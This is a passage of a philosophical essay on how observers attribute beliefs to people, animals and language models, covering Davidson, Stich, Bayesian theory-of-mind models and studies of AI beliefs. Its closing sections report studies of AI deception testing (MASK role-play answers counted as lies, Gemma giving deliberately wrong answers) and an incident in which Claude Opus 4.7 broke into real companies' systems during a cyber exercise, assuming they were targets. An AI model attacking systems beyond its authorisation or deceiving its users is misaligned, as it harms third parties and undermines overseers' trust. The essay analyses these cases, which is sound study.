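2. It learns that somebody moved Tom while he was unconscious.
3. It replaces "Shakey's" with two names, and works out which of its earlier statements belong to which.

Tom does much the same when somebody tells him what happened. He learns one fact and reorients himself at once, without going through his beliefs about hooks, tables and doors one at a time. McCarthy later made this a design requirement, so that the program would have to change as few sentences as possible. An observer's program must also use two names when it records its own beliefs about the parlours, and keep using one when it records Tom's until he finds out.

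### Who chooses the words?

The observer has to describe the notional world in her own language. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake if its notional world contains flies, but not if it contains small dark moving things. There may be nothing in the frog's eye or tongue that favours either description, and both are human phrases. Dennett's method was supposed to leave out the observer's world, but the observer still has to use her own concepts to say what the notional world contains.

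Dennett's best reply is that he never claimed to do without the observer. On his account, a notional world is a kind of fiction that a theorist makes up to describe a believer. A critic can say in modern English what happens in a medieval poem without claiming that the poet knew modern English. Similarly, an observer can say that there are flies in the frog's notional world without claiming that the frog has our concept of a fly. She leaves out what she knows about the frog's actual surroundings, for example that the thing it is snapping at is made of lead.

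This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't tell the observer which words to use, and she has to choose some. McCarthy thought that one could describe the frog however one liked, but that calling it an eater of dark objects explains less than saying it wants to satisfy its hunger. That is a reason to prefer the second description, but it depends on what the observer wants to explain. Twin Earth makes the difficulty easy to overlook because Putnam tells his readers that two women share everything inside them, and nobody has to say what they share.

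An observer can at least ask a human believer how he thinks of an object. Tom can say, in words he and the observer both understand, whether he thinks of the hook as "the one by the door" or "the one with my coat on it". Frogs and dogs can't answer such questions.

### The dog at the oak tree

Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak tree, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and runs on to the oak, where it rears up, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone who saw this would say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak, and would be right.

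Davidson discusses the story in "Rational Animals" (1982). Suppose that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree that the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. Such questions have answers for Ralph, because he would accept some descriptions of Ortcutt and reject others, but it is hard to see what would count as an answer for the dog. Davidson adds that believing something to be a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is essential, but a creature with none of them isn't thinking of the thing as a tree.

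Davidson also argues, more ambitiously, that a creature with beliefs must be able to grasp that it might be mistaken. To grasp this it must have the concept of a belief, which Davidson thinks it can only get by communicating in a language. The critical reply *Davidson on Believers* notes that this argument denies animals beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes, but not every cognitive capacity. Even so, the requirement looks too strong. Many three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks, but few people would conclude that a three-year-old who says "There's a cat in the tree" doesn't believe it. Davidson could reply that the child is surprised when the cat turns out to be somewhere else, and so already understands something about error, but dogs seem to be surprised in such cases too.

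In 1973, David Armstrong proposed a way around the problem of description. He admits that a dog has none of our concepts of masters, doors or bones, but he thinks that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we are making a de re report. On his account, the dog's belief has the form R(a, b), where *a* is some canine concept that picks out the man we call its master, *b* is one that picks out the thing we call the door, and R is one that applies to much the same pairs of things as our word "at". We don't know what these canine concepts are, and Armstrong says that finding out may take "generations of work by animal psychologists". On his view, an observer who makes a de re report assumes that the dog has some such concepts without committing to any particular ones.

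Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, makes two objections to Armstrong. The one he considers superficial is about English. In an ordinary de re report, listeners can replace one name for a thing with another, but they can't do the same with predicates. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class. By coincidence, the people who are going to audit it are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow on any reading that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Armstrong needs to be able to replace "at" in this way, so he isn't describing the reports that people actually make about dogs. Stich concedes that Armstrong could invent a verb, "believes*", which allows it.

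His more serious objection is that no amount of research would supply the missing content. Fido, the dog in this paper, has seen his master bury a bone and is digging it up. He will do all his tricks for a bone, but he ignores very small and very large ones, and a plastic bone with the right coating would fool him. Suppose psychologists eventually have a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemicals that make Fido treat something as a bone. We still can't say that Fido believes there is a *bone* in front of him, because he knows nothing about what bones are for or where they come from. It would be even worse to say he believes there is an object with those shapes and chemicals in front of him, since only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

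Stich explains this by a general rule about belief reports, which he later developed into his theory of similarity between belief states. People feel able to say exactly what someone believes only if they can assume that he shares much of their own network of beliefs on the subject. Davidson had made a similar point about ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. He asked whether we can be certain they were thinking of the earth at all if they didn't know that it was a large, cool body circling a star. Davidson holds that the shared background has to be mostly true, but Stich thinks that it only has to be shared, since a believer who lacks most of our beliefs is as hard to describe as one who has false ones.

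It is unclear how many surrounding beliefs two believers must share to hold the same belief. McCarthy observes that a chemist learned at school that salt is sodium chloride, and didn't notice this belief changing as he learned more chemistry. If the schoolboy and the chemist share the belief, then many of the beliefs around it can change while it stays the same. But the schoolboy could keep expressing his belief in the same words, and Fido has no words, so the example may not apply to him.

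Stich's answer to whether animals have beliefs paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Fido's inner states may interact with perception, desire and each other as human beliefs do, even if nobody can say what their content is. If every belief had to have a content that we can express, a scientist of the distant future who explained a theory completely unfamiliar to us to his students would have no beliefs about it, which is absurd. But if we can't say what a belief's content is, it is hard to see how we could call the belief true or false. Stich thinks the everyday concept of belief requires both the right interactions and a content we can express, and doesn't determine what to say when a state meets only one of these requirements.

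McCarthy would probably have been satisfied with this. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complains that philosophers destroy useful concepts such as belief by demanding a definition that works in every conceivable situation. He thinks these concepts have meaning only within approximate theories. Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, makes the observer's part in belief permanent. On his view, to believe something is to live in a pattern that some actual attributor identifies with taking the world to be a certain way. His cat Anouk can believe that it is dinner time because people recognise the pattern, but their recognition doesn't show how much of "dinner time" comes from Anouk.

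### Is "up" our word too?

An observer of Malcolm's dog might follow Armstrong and say, "The dog believes of the oak that the cat is up it." This deals well with Davidson's question about the oldest tree in sight, because "the oak" only picks out a tree. The observer could just as well say "the oldest tree in sight", and the dog needn't think of the tree in either way. Unlike Ralph's connection to Helen, the dog's connection to the tree is not in doubt, because the dog can see the oak and has its paws on it. The observer can also put "the cat" outside the that-clause, because the dog was chasing that particular cat.

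Even with the cat and the tree moved outside the belief clause, the words "is up" remain inside it. Quine's notation relates the dog to a cat, a tree and an attribute, and the observer has to name the attribute. She can try to move the attribute outside too, by saying that the dog takes the cat and the tree to stand in a relation that she calls "being up". But she needs some reason to think that the dog's relation is the one she means. She also says that the moon is up and that prices are up, and the dog's relation presumably covers neither. All the cats the dog has seen up trees were also out of reach, and most were among leaves, so the dog might instead be thinking of the cat as out of reach or among leaves.

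So the de re reply works for the oak and the cat but leaves Davidson's question about "up" unanswered. This is a smaller problem than Stich's argument suggests, because the observer can learn more about the dog without finding a perfect sentence for its belief. She can see that the dog is mistaken, since its behaviour would have been appropriate if the cat had been in the oak, but the cat is in the maple. She can therefore state, in her own words, a condition under which the dog would have been right.

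She can also test some of the alternatives. She could let the dog chase the cat behind a high fence, where the cat is out of reach but on the ground. If the dog rears up and barks at the sky, "up" was a poor description of what the dog took the cat to be, and "out of reach" may be a better one. If the dog pushes its nose under the fence, she has some reason to keep "up". She could also try a cat on a low branch, or a bare tree in winter. Each result may rule out some of her descriptions, but she can only test the ones she has thought of.

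## Can the observer's inference be written as a calculation?

The observer of Malcolm's dog has a list of descriptions, such as "up" and "out of reach", and watches the dog to choose between them. Psychologists and computer scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation called Bayesian theory of mind, after Thomas Bayes's rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The observer assumes that the believer acts more or less sensibly, given what he believes and wants. She works out how likely his action would be under each possible belief, then uses those likelihoods to infer what he believes.

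If she already knows his goal, the rule is:

P(b | a) = P(a | b) × P(b) / Σ [P(a | b′) × P(b′)]

- *a* is the action she has seen, and *b* is a belief state he might be in.
- P(b), the prior, is the probability she gave to that belief state before he acted.
- P(a | b), the likelihood, is the probability that he would act like this if he were in that belief state.
- P(b | a), the posterior, is the probability she should give to the belief state now.
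- Σ means that she adds up the product in the brackets for every belief state b′ on her list. Dividing by this total makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The list of belief states is her hypothesis space.

Her assumption that he acts sensibly comes in through the likelihoods. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, calculate them with a common rule:

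P(a | b, g) = exp(−β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(−β × Q(a′))

Here *g* is the believer's goal, and Q(a) is the number of steps he would need to reach that goal after action *a* if the world were as he believes. The sum covers all the actions a′ open to him. The number β measures how reliably he chooses the action with the lower Q. If β is 0, he acts at random, and if it is very large, he almost always chooses that action. With β at 1 and a choice between two boxes, about 90% of the time he will go to the one he thinks is right if going to the other would take him 2.2 extra steps.

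This observer is more forgiving than Dennett's, who starts by assuming perfect rationality. But she expects only random slips, which are rarer the worse their consequences would be. She has no reason to expect the boy at the lemonade stand to be worse at subtraction than at recognising coins.

### A key in one of two boxes

Suppose a man wants a key that is in one of two boxes. He may believe it is in box 1, believe it is in box 2, or be unsure. An observer who doesn't know where the key is sees him walk to box 2.

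| His belief state | Prior | Chance of walking to box 2 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes box 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Believes box 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Unsure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. The observer now thinks the other person probably believes the key is in box 2.

A second observer knows that the key is in box 1. She projects this onto the man, so before he moves she thinks he probably believes it too.

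| His belief state | Prior | Chance of walking to box 2 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes box 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Believes box 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Unsure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

She saw the same action and used the same rule, but she thinks it slightly more likely that he is unsure than that he has a false belief. His walk to box 2 is nine times as likely if he believes the key is there as it is if he believes it is in box 1. For both observers, it therefore multiplies the odds that he believes box 2 rather than box 1 by nine. The first observer started with even odds and ends with 9 to 1, while the second started with odds of 1 to 7 and ends with 9 to 7.

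If he makes the same choice on another occasion, with the same belief, the second observer's posteriors become about 0.05, 0.59 and 0.36. More evidence of this kind would bring the two observers closer together. The curse of knowledge may work partly by shifting people's priors. But the second observer's priors may be reasonable. If the man was probably in the room when someone put the key in box 1, she is right to expect him to know where it is. Her priors are unreasonable only if they come from her own knowledge and not from what he could have seen.

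### Beliefs missing from the list

If the observer gives a belief state a prior of 0, its posterior will be 0 whatever the evidence, because multiplying the likelihood by 0 always gives 0. The observer also can't infer a belief they have never thought of, because the table has no row for it.

Suppose the man actually believes that the key is on the floor behind box 2. This belief would also make him walk to box 2, but the first observer hasn't listed it, so she gives a probability of 0.72 to his believing that the key is *in* the box. Then he walks round the box without opening it. If this had only a 1% chance under each of her three belief states, she multiplies every row by 0.01 and divides by the new total, which is also 0.01. Her posteriors don't change, so she remains just as confident in a belief he doesn't have, even though all her hypotheses made his action unlikely.

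She can tell from the total that her list explains his second action badly, because the total was 0.50 when he walked to box 2 and 0.01 when he walked round it. But she can't work out from the rule what to add to the list. She has to think of the floor behind the box herself, just as the observer of the dog had to think of "out of reach".

### Keys, doors and gems

To test whether people reason in this way, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a model of an observer and compared it with human observers (*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2024). Both were given animations of a player in a maze who wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the player may need a key of the right colour from one of two or three closed boxes. The animations don't show which gem the player wants or what the player thinks is in the boxes.

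The researchers first asked 42 people to watch some of the 20 scenarios and describe the player's beliefs, which gave them 469 usable sentences. Some were about what the player believed at the end of the animation and others about what the player had believed at the start. A further 94 people rated a selection of the first kind for how likely they were to be true, and 104 people rated a selection of the second kind. The model rated the same sentences as follows:

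1. It lists every combination of a goal, an arrangement of keys and a set of initial beliefs that it allows. There are between 120 and several thousand of these, depending on the scenario.
2. For each combination, it works out what the player would see on opening a box, how the player's beliefs would change, and how likely each of the player's moves would be.
3. It uses Bayes's rule to give each combination a probability.
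4. A language model translates the sentence into a formula, and the program adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the formula is true.

The program then adjusts the result so that a sentence scores 0.5 if there is no evidence for or against it. This matches how people seem to use the scale. They don't rate a vague claim highly just because it would be true in many possible situations.

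In one scenario, the player first walks away from box 3. People and the model both gave a fairly high rating to the statement "The player believes that box 3 is empty". The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, and both ratings fell. Ratings fell less for the claim that the player had *initially* believed box 3 was empty, since he might have changed his mind after looking in box 2.

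The table shows how closely each observer's ratings followed the average human ratings.

| Observer | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 |
| Model that expects the player to head straight for the gem, without planning to fetch keys | 0.40 |
| Model that assumes all the player's beliefs are true | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, with its best prompt | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its best prompt | 0.23 |

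The model that assumes true beliefs does worst here because players go to boxes that turn out to be empty, which someone with only true beliefs would have no reason to do. The same model matched people's ratings well (a correlation of 0.92) in Ying and colleagues' earlier experiment, where the player did know what was in every box.

The researchers chose some of the full model's settings to fit the human ratings, which could have made the model look more accurate than it is. However, even with the probability thresholds that gave the worst match, within a reasonable range, the correlation was 0.71. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the best language models of 2026.

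The full model matched people's judgments least well on knowledge. In one scenario, the player walks confidently past two boxes towards a third. The model treats any true belief as knowledge, so it rates it fairly likely that the player knows what is in the third box. People were more inclined to say that the player doesn't know, presumably because the player hasn't looked inside. For sentences about what the player initially knew, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's was only 0.31, even when the researchers supplied correct translations. This fits the view of Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues that people don't work out what someone knows by first working out what he believes.

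The model also considers only a limited set of beliefs the player might hold. To keep this set small, the researchers divided the player's confidence into three equal parts and considered every way of distributing them among the possible arrangements of keys. With only two arrangements, the player could give the first a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The model could not represent a player who thought the two equally likely, and would have to describe that player as leaning slightly one way or the other, whatever the player did.

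### De re and de dicto as formulas

The formulas that Ying and colleagues use can express the difference between de dicto and de re reports. In their notation, Pr(player, φ) is the probability that the player gives to a claim φ, and "believes(player, φ)" means that this probability is at least 0.75. Suppose someone says, "The player believes that a red key is in box 2." The de dicto reading is:

believes(player, ∃k (key(k) ∧ iscolor(k, red) ∧ inside(k, box2)))

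The de re reading is:

∃k (key(k) ∧ iscolor(k, red) ∧ believes(player, inside(k, box2)))

The quantifier ∃k is inside "believes" in the de dicto formula and outside it in the de re formula, as in Quine's two formulas about spies. Its position can affect whether a report is true. Suppose there are two red keys, and the player is certain that exactly one of them is in box 2 but thinks it equally likely to be either. The player gives a probability of 1 to there being a red key in box 2, so the de dicto report is true. But the player gives each particular key a probability of only 0.5 of being there, which is below 0.75, so the de re report is false.

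Conversely, the de re report can be true and the de dicto report false if the player is sure that a certain key is in box 2 but thinks it is blue. The description "red" is then the observer's, because iscolor(k, red) is outside the belief.

Ying and colleagues already put a quantifier outside the player's probabilities for claims such as "The player is sure of the colour of the key in box 4". This claim is true if there is some colour such that the player gives a probability of at least 0.95 to the key in box 4 being that colour. A player who is certain that the box contains a key, but can't tell whether it is red or blue, doesn't meet this condition.

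This notation can represent Quine's spies example but not his Ortcutt example. The observer and the player share one list of objects, so a variable *k* that stands for a certain key also stands for that key in the player's beliefs. The player can be wrong about where the key is or what colour it is, but can't mistake one key for two. To represent Ralph's beliefs, the observer would need to give them two entries for Ortcutt and record that both stand for the same man, much as McCarthy's program needs two names once it has the information that Tom has been in two pizza parlours.

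### Which beliefs people report

Even an observer with the right probabilities has to choose which belief to report. When the player walks to box 1, she could say that he believes there is a blue key in it, or that he believes box 2, which he has already opened, is empty. She may be more certain of the second report, but the first better explains where he is going.

Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, asked 41 people to watch 18 similar scenarios and rank three statements about the player's beliefs in each, according to which they would be most likely to give. The researchers compared the rankings with three measures:

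- **Accuracy** is how probable the statement is, given what the player has done.
- **Informativity** is how much the statement would change the probabilities of a listener who can see the maze but hasn't drawn any conclusions from the player's moves.
- **Causal relevance** depends on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and on how likely the player's actions would be with it. It also takes account of how probable the belief was beforehand.

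Causal relevance alone had a correlation of 0.81 with people's rankings, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and all three together reached 0.82.

People may still care about the truth despite the low figure for accuracy. The researchers chose only plausible statements because they expected people to reject false ones. The measures also overlap a good deal, since a belief that explains an action is usually likely and informative too. But if people choose reports that explain actions, this may be why it seems so natural to say that Malcolm's dog thinks the cat is up the oak, since that explains the barking. "The dog thinks the cat is up the oldest tree in sight" would add nothing to that explanation, even if it were true.

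### When behaviour doesn't separate goals from mistakes

The man in the key example wants the key, and the observer knows this. Suppose instead that he wants to avoid it, perhaps because he has promised not to touch it. If he believes it is in box 1, he will probably walk to box 2. The chances of 0.1 and 0.9 swap, and so do the posteriors. The observer now assigns a probability of 0.72 to the man believing that the key is in box 1, and 0.08 to him believing that it is in box 2.

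If she thinks he is equally likely to want the key and to want to avoid it, she learns nothing about his beliefs. His walk to box 2 then has a probability of 0.5 under every belief state, so her posteriors equal her priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

It would help to watch what he does when he opens a box. If he finds the key and takes it, he probably wanted it. This inference assumes that people usually take what they want and leave what they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they show that an observer needs some assumption of this kind even if it knows what an agent would do in every possible situation.

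They call the agent's complete pattern of behaviour its policy, π. They suppose that it results from a reward function R, which records how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. The observer knows π and wants to find p and R such that:

p(R) = π

Many pairs satisfy this equation. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs:

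- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- The agent values doing exactly what it does in each situation, and it always chooses the action it values most.
- The agent values *not* doing what it does, and it always chooses the action it values least.

All three fit the man's behaviour perfectly and predict the same behaviour in future. They also can't be ruled out as too contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the shortest program that describes one of these pairs is at most slightly longer than the shortest that describes any pair fitting the behaviour. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of someone's values and biases would be much longer. Preferring simple explanations therefore favours the absurd ones. It also gives no reason to choose a realistic account over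 its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite values and always acts against them.

Their equation has no separate term for beliefs. They mention false beliefs among the things that make people depart from rationality, so a false belief would be part of the planner. Observers who want to know what the man believes must therefore also decide whether to explain his walk to an empty box by a false belief, an unusual goal or a failure to act on what he believes. Unless they assume something about his goal and about whether he acts on his beliefs, they can't tell from his behaviour which explanation is right.

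Davidson described a similar problem with speech, where the interpreter observes only the combined result of what a speaker means and what he believes. Like him, Armstrong and Mindermann think that observers solve the problem by adding their own assumptions, which they call "normative" because they concern what it is reasonable to want and to do. They conclude that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The models of Ying and colleagues also contain such assumptions, since their player always wants a gem and never tries to stay as far away from it as possible.

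Dennett could reply that the absurd pairs don't undermine his method, because an observer who uses it starts by asking what the agent ought to want. This is a good defence, but it means that successful prediction can't be the only reason to accept a belief attribution, since the absurd pairs predict equally well.

### Language models as attributors

Ying and colleagues had to write down the goals and belief states that their model considers. Nobody does this for a language model, which learns to predict text, including a lot of text about what people think, and may have picked up many of the assumptions that human observers share. In their maze experiment, though, GPT-4o often gave ratings of 0.8 or more to claims that people thought quite unlikely, as if it gave too little weight to the evidence against them.

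In a larger study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) put 13,000 questions to 24 models to test whether they can keep track of a belief they have reason to think false. The newer models acknowledged a false belief 95% of the time when it was someone else's ("Mary believes that ...") but only 62.6% of the time when it was the user's ("I believe that ..."). GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% for users' true beliefs and 64.4% for their false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

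James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the claim is a myth. Zou thinks this matters in fields such as medicine, where an adviser needs to know what someone believes to help them.

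The results for Mary suggest that this mistake has an explanation other than projection. If the models couldn't separate what they had learned about the brain from what someone else thinks, they should have made the same mistake about her. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), newer models were only 1.6% less accurate about other people's beliefs when those beliefs were false, and the models corrected users instead of acknowledging what they believed. In ordinary conversation, someone who says "I believe the shop closes at six" is usually talking about the shop and would welcome a correction. A model may have learned to respond to such remarks by correcting them, and then do the same when the user is asking about his own belief. Its answer is still wrong, but not necessarily because it can't represent the belief.

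Those models date from early 2025 or before. The newer *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public parameters on a version of the false-belief task. Each of the 12 stories has versions in which the character sees the object move and others in which he is away. The text then breaks off at a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the ...". In the main test, the researchers measured whether each model gave a higher probability to "box", where John had left the book, or to "basket", where it is now. They didn't ask the models a question.

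Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their predictions according to whether John had seen the move. The best model chose the right place in 74.5% of cases, the average model in 56.4%, and people in 82.7%. Models with ten times as many parameters did about 8 percentage points better. But the largest had about 32 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and in the main test the models could not reason in writing before choosing a word. The study is therefore better evidence about how much one can learn about belief from patterns in text than about what the strongest models can do.

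Trott and colleagues also used the models to find a new effect in people. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the last sentence said he "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he "looks" for it there. Readers may have learned that a speaker who agreed with John would often say "knows", so "thinks" hints at a mistake. The effect was no larger in people than in many of the models, so people could have picked it up from language alone. An experimenter who asks where John thinks the book is may therefore be giving a small hint that he is wrong.

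## What does a language model's behaviour show about its beliefs?

In the stories about John's book, the language model had to work out what somebody else believed, but people also attribute beliefs to the models themselves. A programmer may complain that Google's Gemini thinks she is using one software tool when she is using another, and correct it so that its next answer is more useful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives this example and notes that such attributions take no effort and often predict the model's behaviour well.

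An observer can ask a language model which descriptions of a thing it accepts and get an answer, which she can't do with Malcolm's dog. But the answers are part of the behaviour she is trying to interpret. Before using them as evidence, she has to decide whether a system that learned to predict text has beliefs at all, and whether a belief it seems to have in one conversation will persist in the next.

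### What would make a state a belief?

Following Dennett's intentional stance, Smith and his co-authors hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it lets us predict its behaviour. They accept that this leaves the content of many beliefs partly open. For example, someone who has forgotten his office keycard might say he left it at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, because each belief would lead him to act in much the same way.

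Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that successful prediction is not enough to attribute beliefs to a model. In their view, a model's ability to name the capital of France does not show that it knows, and therefore believes, what the capital is. People can also learn from a dictionary or from animal tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

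They add that even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with my imagining just because it is false. If I believe it, the belief is defective. Their argument about language models then runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is a state that is supposed to be true.
2. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text.
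3. The internal states of a model with only this training are supposed to help with prediction. A false but simple picture of the world might help more than a true one, and would then be doing its job.
4. So these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world.

Most people use models that have had further training, in which human raters may reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that truth can then become part of what a model's internal states are for, so some of those states may be beliefs. They mention the objection that raters can only reward what they think is true. This doesn't seem decisive, since a schoolteacher also marks answers by what she thinks is true, and her pupils still acquire beliefs.

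They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. The observer asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and calculates:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability the model gives to replies that agree, such as "yes", and ds(p) is the total for replies that disagree. If a model gives 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to avoiding the question, its strength of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Hofweber and his co-authors say that this measure won't work for a model that has learned to lie. The result also depends on how the observer words *p*. Ralph would say yes to "Is the man in the brown hat a spy?" and no to "Is Ortcutt a spy?", and a model may likewise give different answers about the same thing when it is described in two ways.

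Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make a case for belief in what they call language agents. These are programs that store observations, goals and plans as English sentences and give them to a language model when it has to decide what to do. In a simulated town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round inviting the other residents and asking what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare such agents with several accounts of belief:

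| What the account requires for belief | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|
| Being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true | Yes |
| Behaviour that an interpreter can make sense of as rational, given the belief | Yes |
| An inner state that has the content of the belief and causes behaviour in the right way | Yes, because the stored sentence does this |
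| Dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as to act | Only as a borderline case, if they aren't conscious |
| The role that belief turns out to have in human psychology | Perhaps not |

An observer can read the sentences an agent stores in a file, which she could never do with Ralph. But on the third account, a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it has the right effect on what the agent does. If the file contains "The party is on Tuesday" but the agent keeps preparing for Wednesday, she shouldn't conclude that it believes the party is on Tuesday.

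### What do a model's words stand for?

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the idea that a language model is like a library, which contains many true sentences about France but doesn't believe any of them. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human text behind them. They think new names are a harder problem, because if a model makes up a name for something nobody has named before, there is no earlier human use for the name to inherit its meaning from. It would be easier to explain how the name refers if the model had beliefs and intentions, and someone who shares Dennett's view of belief can accept that it has them.

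Familiar names are easier to explain. A student can refer to the mathematician Peano even if everything she believes about him is false, because she got his name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's training text has a similar history, which may be enough for the model's words to refer. Their argument is in the same externalist tradition as Twin Earth. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also start from externalism in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), but warn that philosophers built their theories around human speakers and need to generalise them before applying them to machines.

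If this is right, the people who wrote the training text and the prompt help determine what a model's sentence is about. An observer can then report that the model said *of Paris* that it is the capital of France. She can't yet report that the model believes it, because a dictionary's entry for Paris is also about Paris, and a dictionary has no beliefs.

### Belief or role?

Observers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another. If it then says something different, they conclude it is lying. Smith and colleagues think this can be a mistake, because a model may treat a description of a situation as a role to play.

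One of their examples comes from MASK, a set of test prompts about honesty. In the prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and there has been an incident that it could easily cover up. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that they are, but first describes how it snaps to attention with adrenaline in its veins. Under the test's rules this is a lie, but it reads more like a scene from a thriller, and a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often guessed AI research. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always said that it was Gemini.

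They got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and they conclude that the prompt had really changed its belief about itself. One could object that Gemini was only following instructions. They reply that "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and neither did prompts to be some obviously fictional character. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because someone told to pretend may reasonably stop when asked a serious question, while someone told "You are Qwen" hasn't been given permission to stop.

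Even when a model gives an answer it knows to be false, it may not be trying to deceive. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, says the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gives a wrong letter and then explains that it did so on purpose. An observer who saw only the letter would probably say that Gemma wanted the user to believe the answer.

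Observers can usually guess an animal's goal, but researchers disagree about which goals a language model has, if any. They are like the observer who didn't know whether the man wanted the key or wanted to avoid it. They also can't check a model's words against its actions in a plain conversation, as they could with a person, because everything a chatbot does is more text. Smith and his co-authors therefore suggest studying models that act, although they expect the behaviour of such models in realistic settings to be often just as hard to interpret.

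### Real companies in a simulated exercise

In 2026 developers described several cases in which models did act. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which a Claude model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

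In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and took it for the intended one. It is hard to say which company the model's sentences were then about, because the exercise used the name for a fictional company but the model was now using it for whatever it had found. The model had one name for two companies, as Tom had one name for two pizza parlours. This differs from Ralph's case, in which he has two ways of thinking about one man.

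An observer can avoid this difficulty by picking out the real company herself and reporting what the model took it to be. In all four runs of this exercise, the model eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. For those two runs, the reports come out like this:

| Report about Opus 4.7 | Before it recognised the system as real | Afterwards |
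|---|---|---|
| It believes *of* the real company that it is part of the exercise. | True | True |
| It believes *that* a real company is part of the exercise. | False | True |
| It believes *that* it is attacking a real company. | False | True |

So the model believed of a real company that it was a permitted target, if being part of the exercise counts as permission. Whether the model believed that it was attacking a real company depends on which moment we consider. Even afterwards, it isn't clear whether it thought the company had agreed to take part or only that the organisers had chosen it.

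The evidence about the other two runs is weaker. Anthropic writes that whenever the model recognised a real system and carried on, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's account of the incident mentions such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic has not released the transcripts of the runs, to protect the companies, so outsiders can't check whether the model in the other two thought it had permission or never considered the question.

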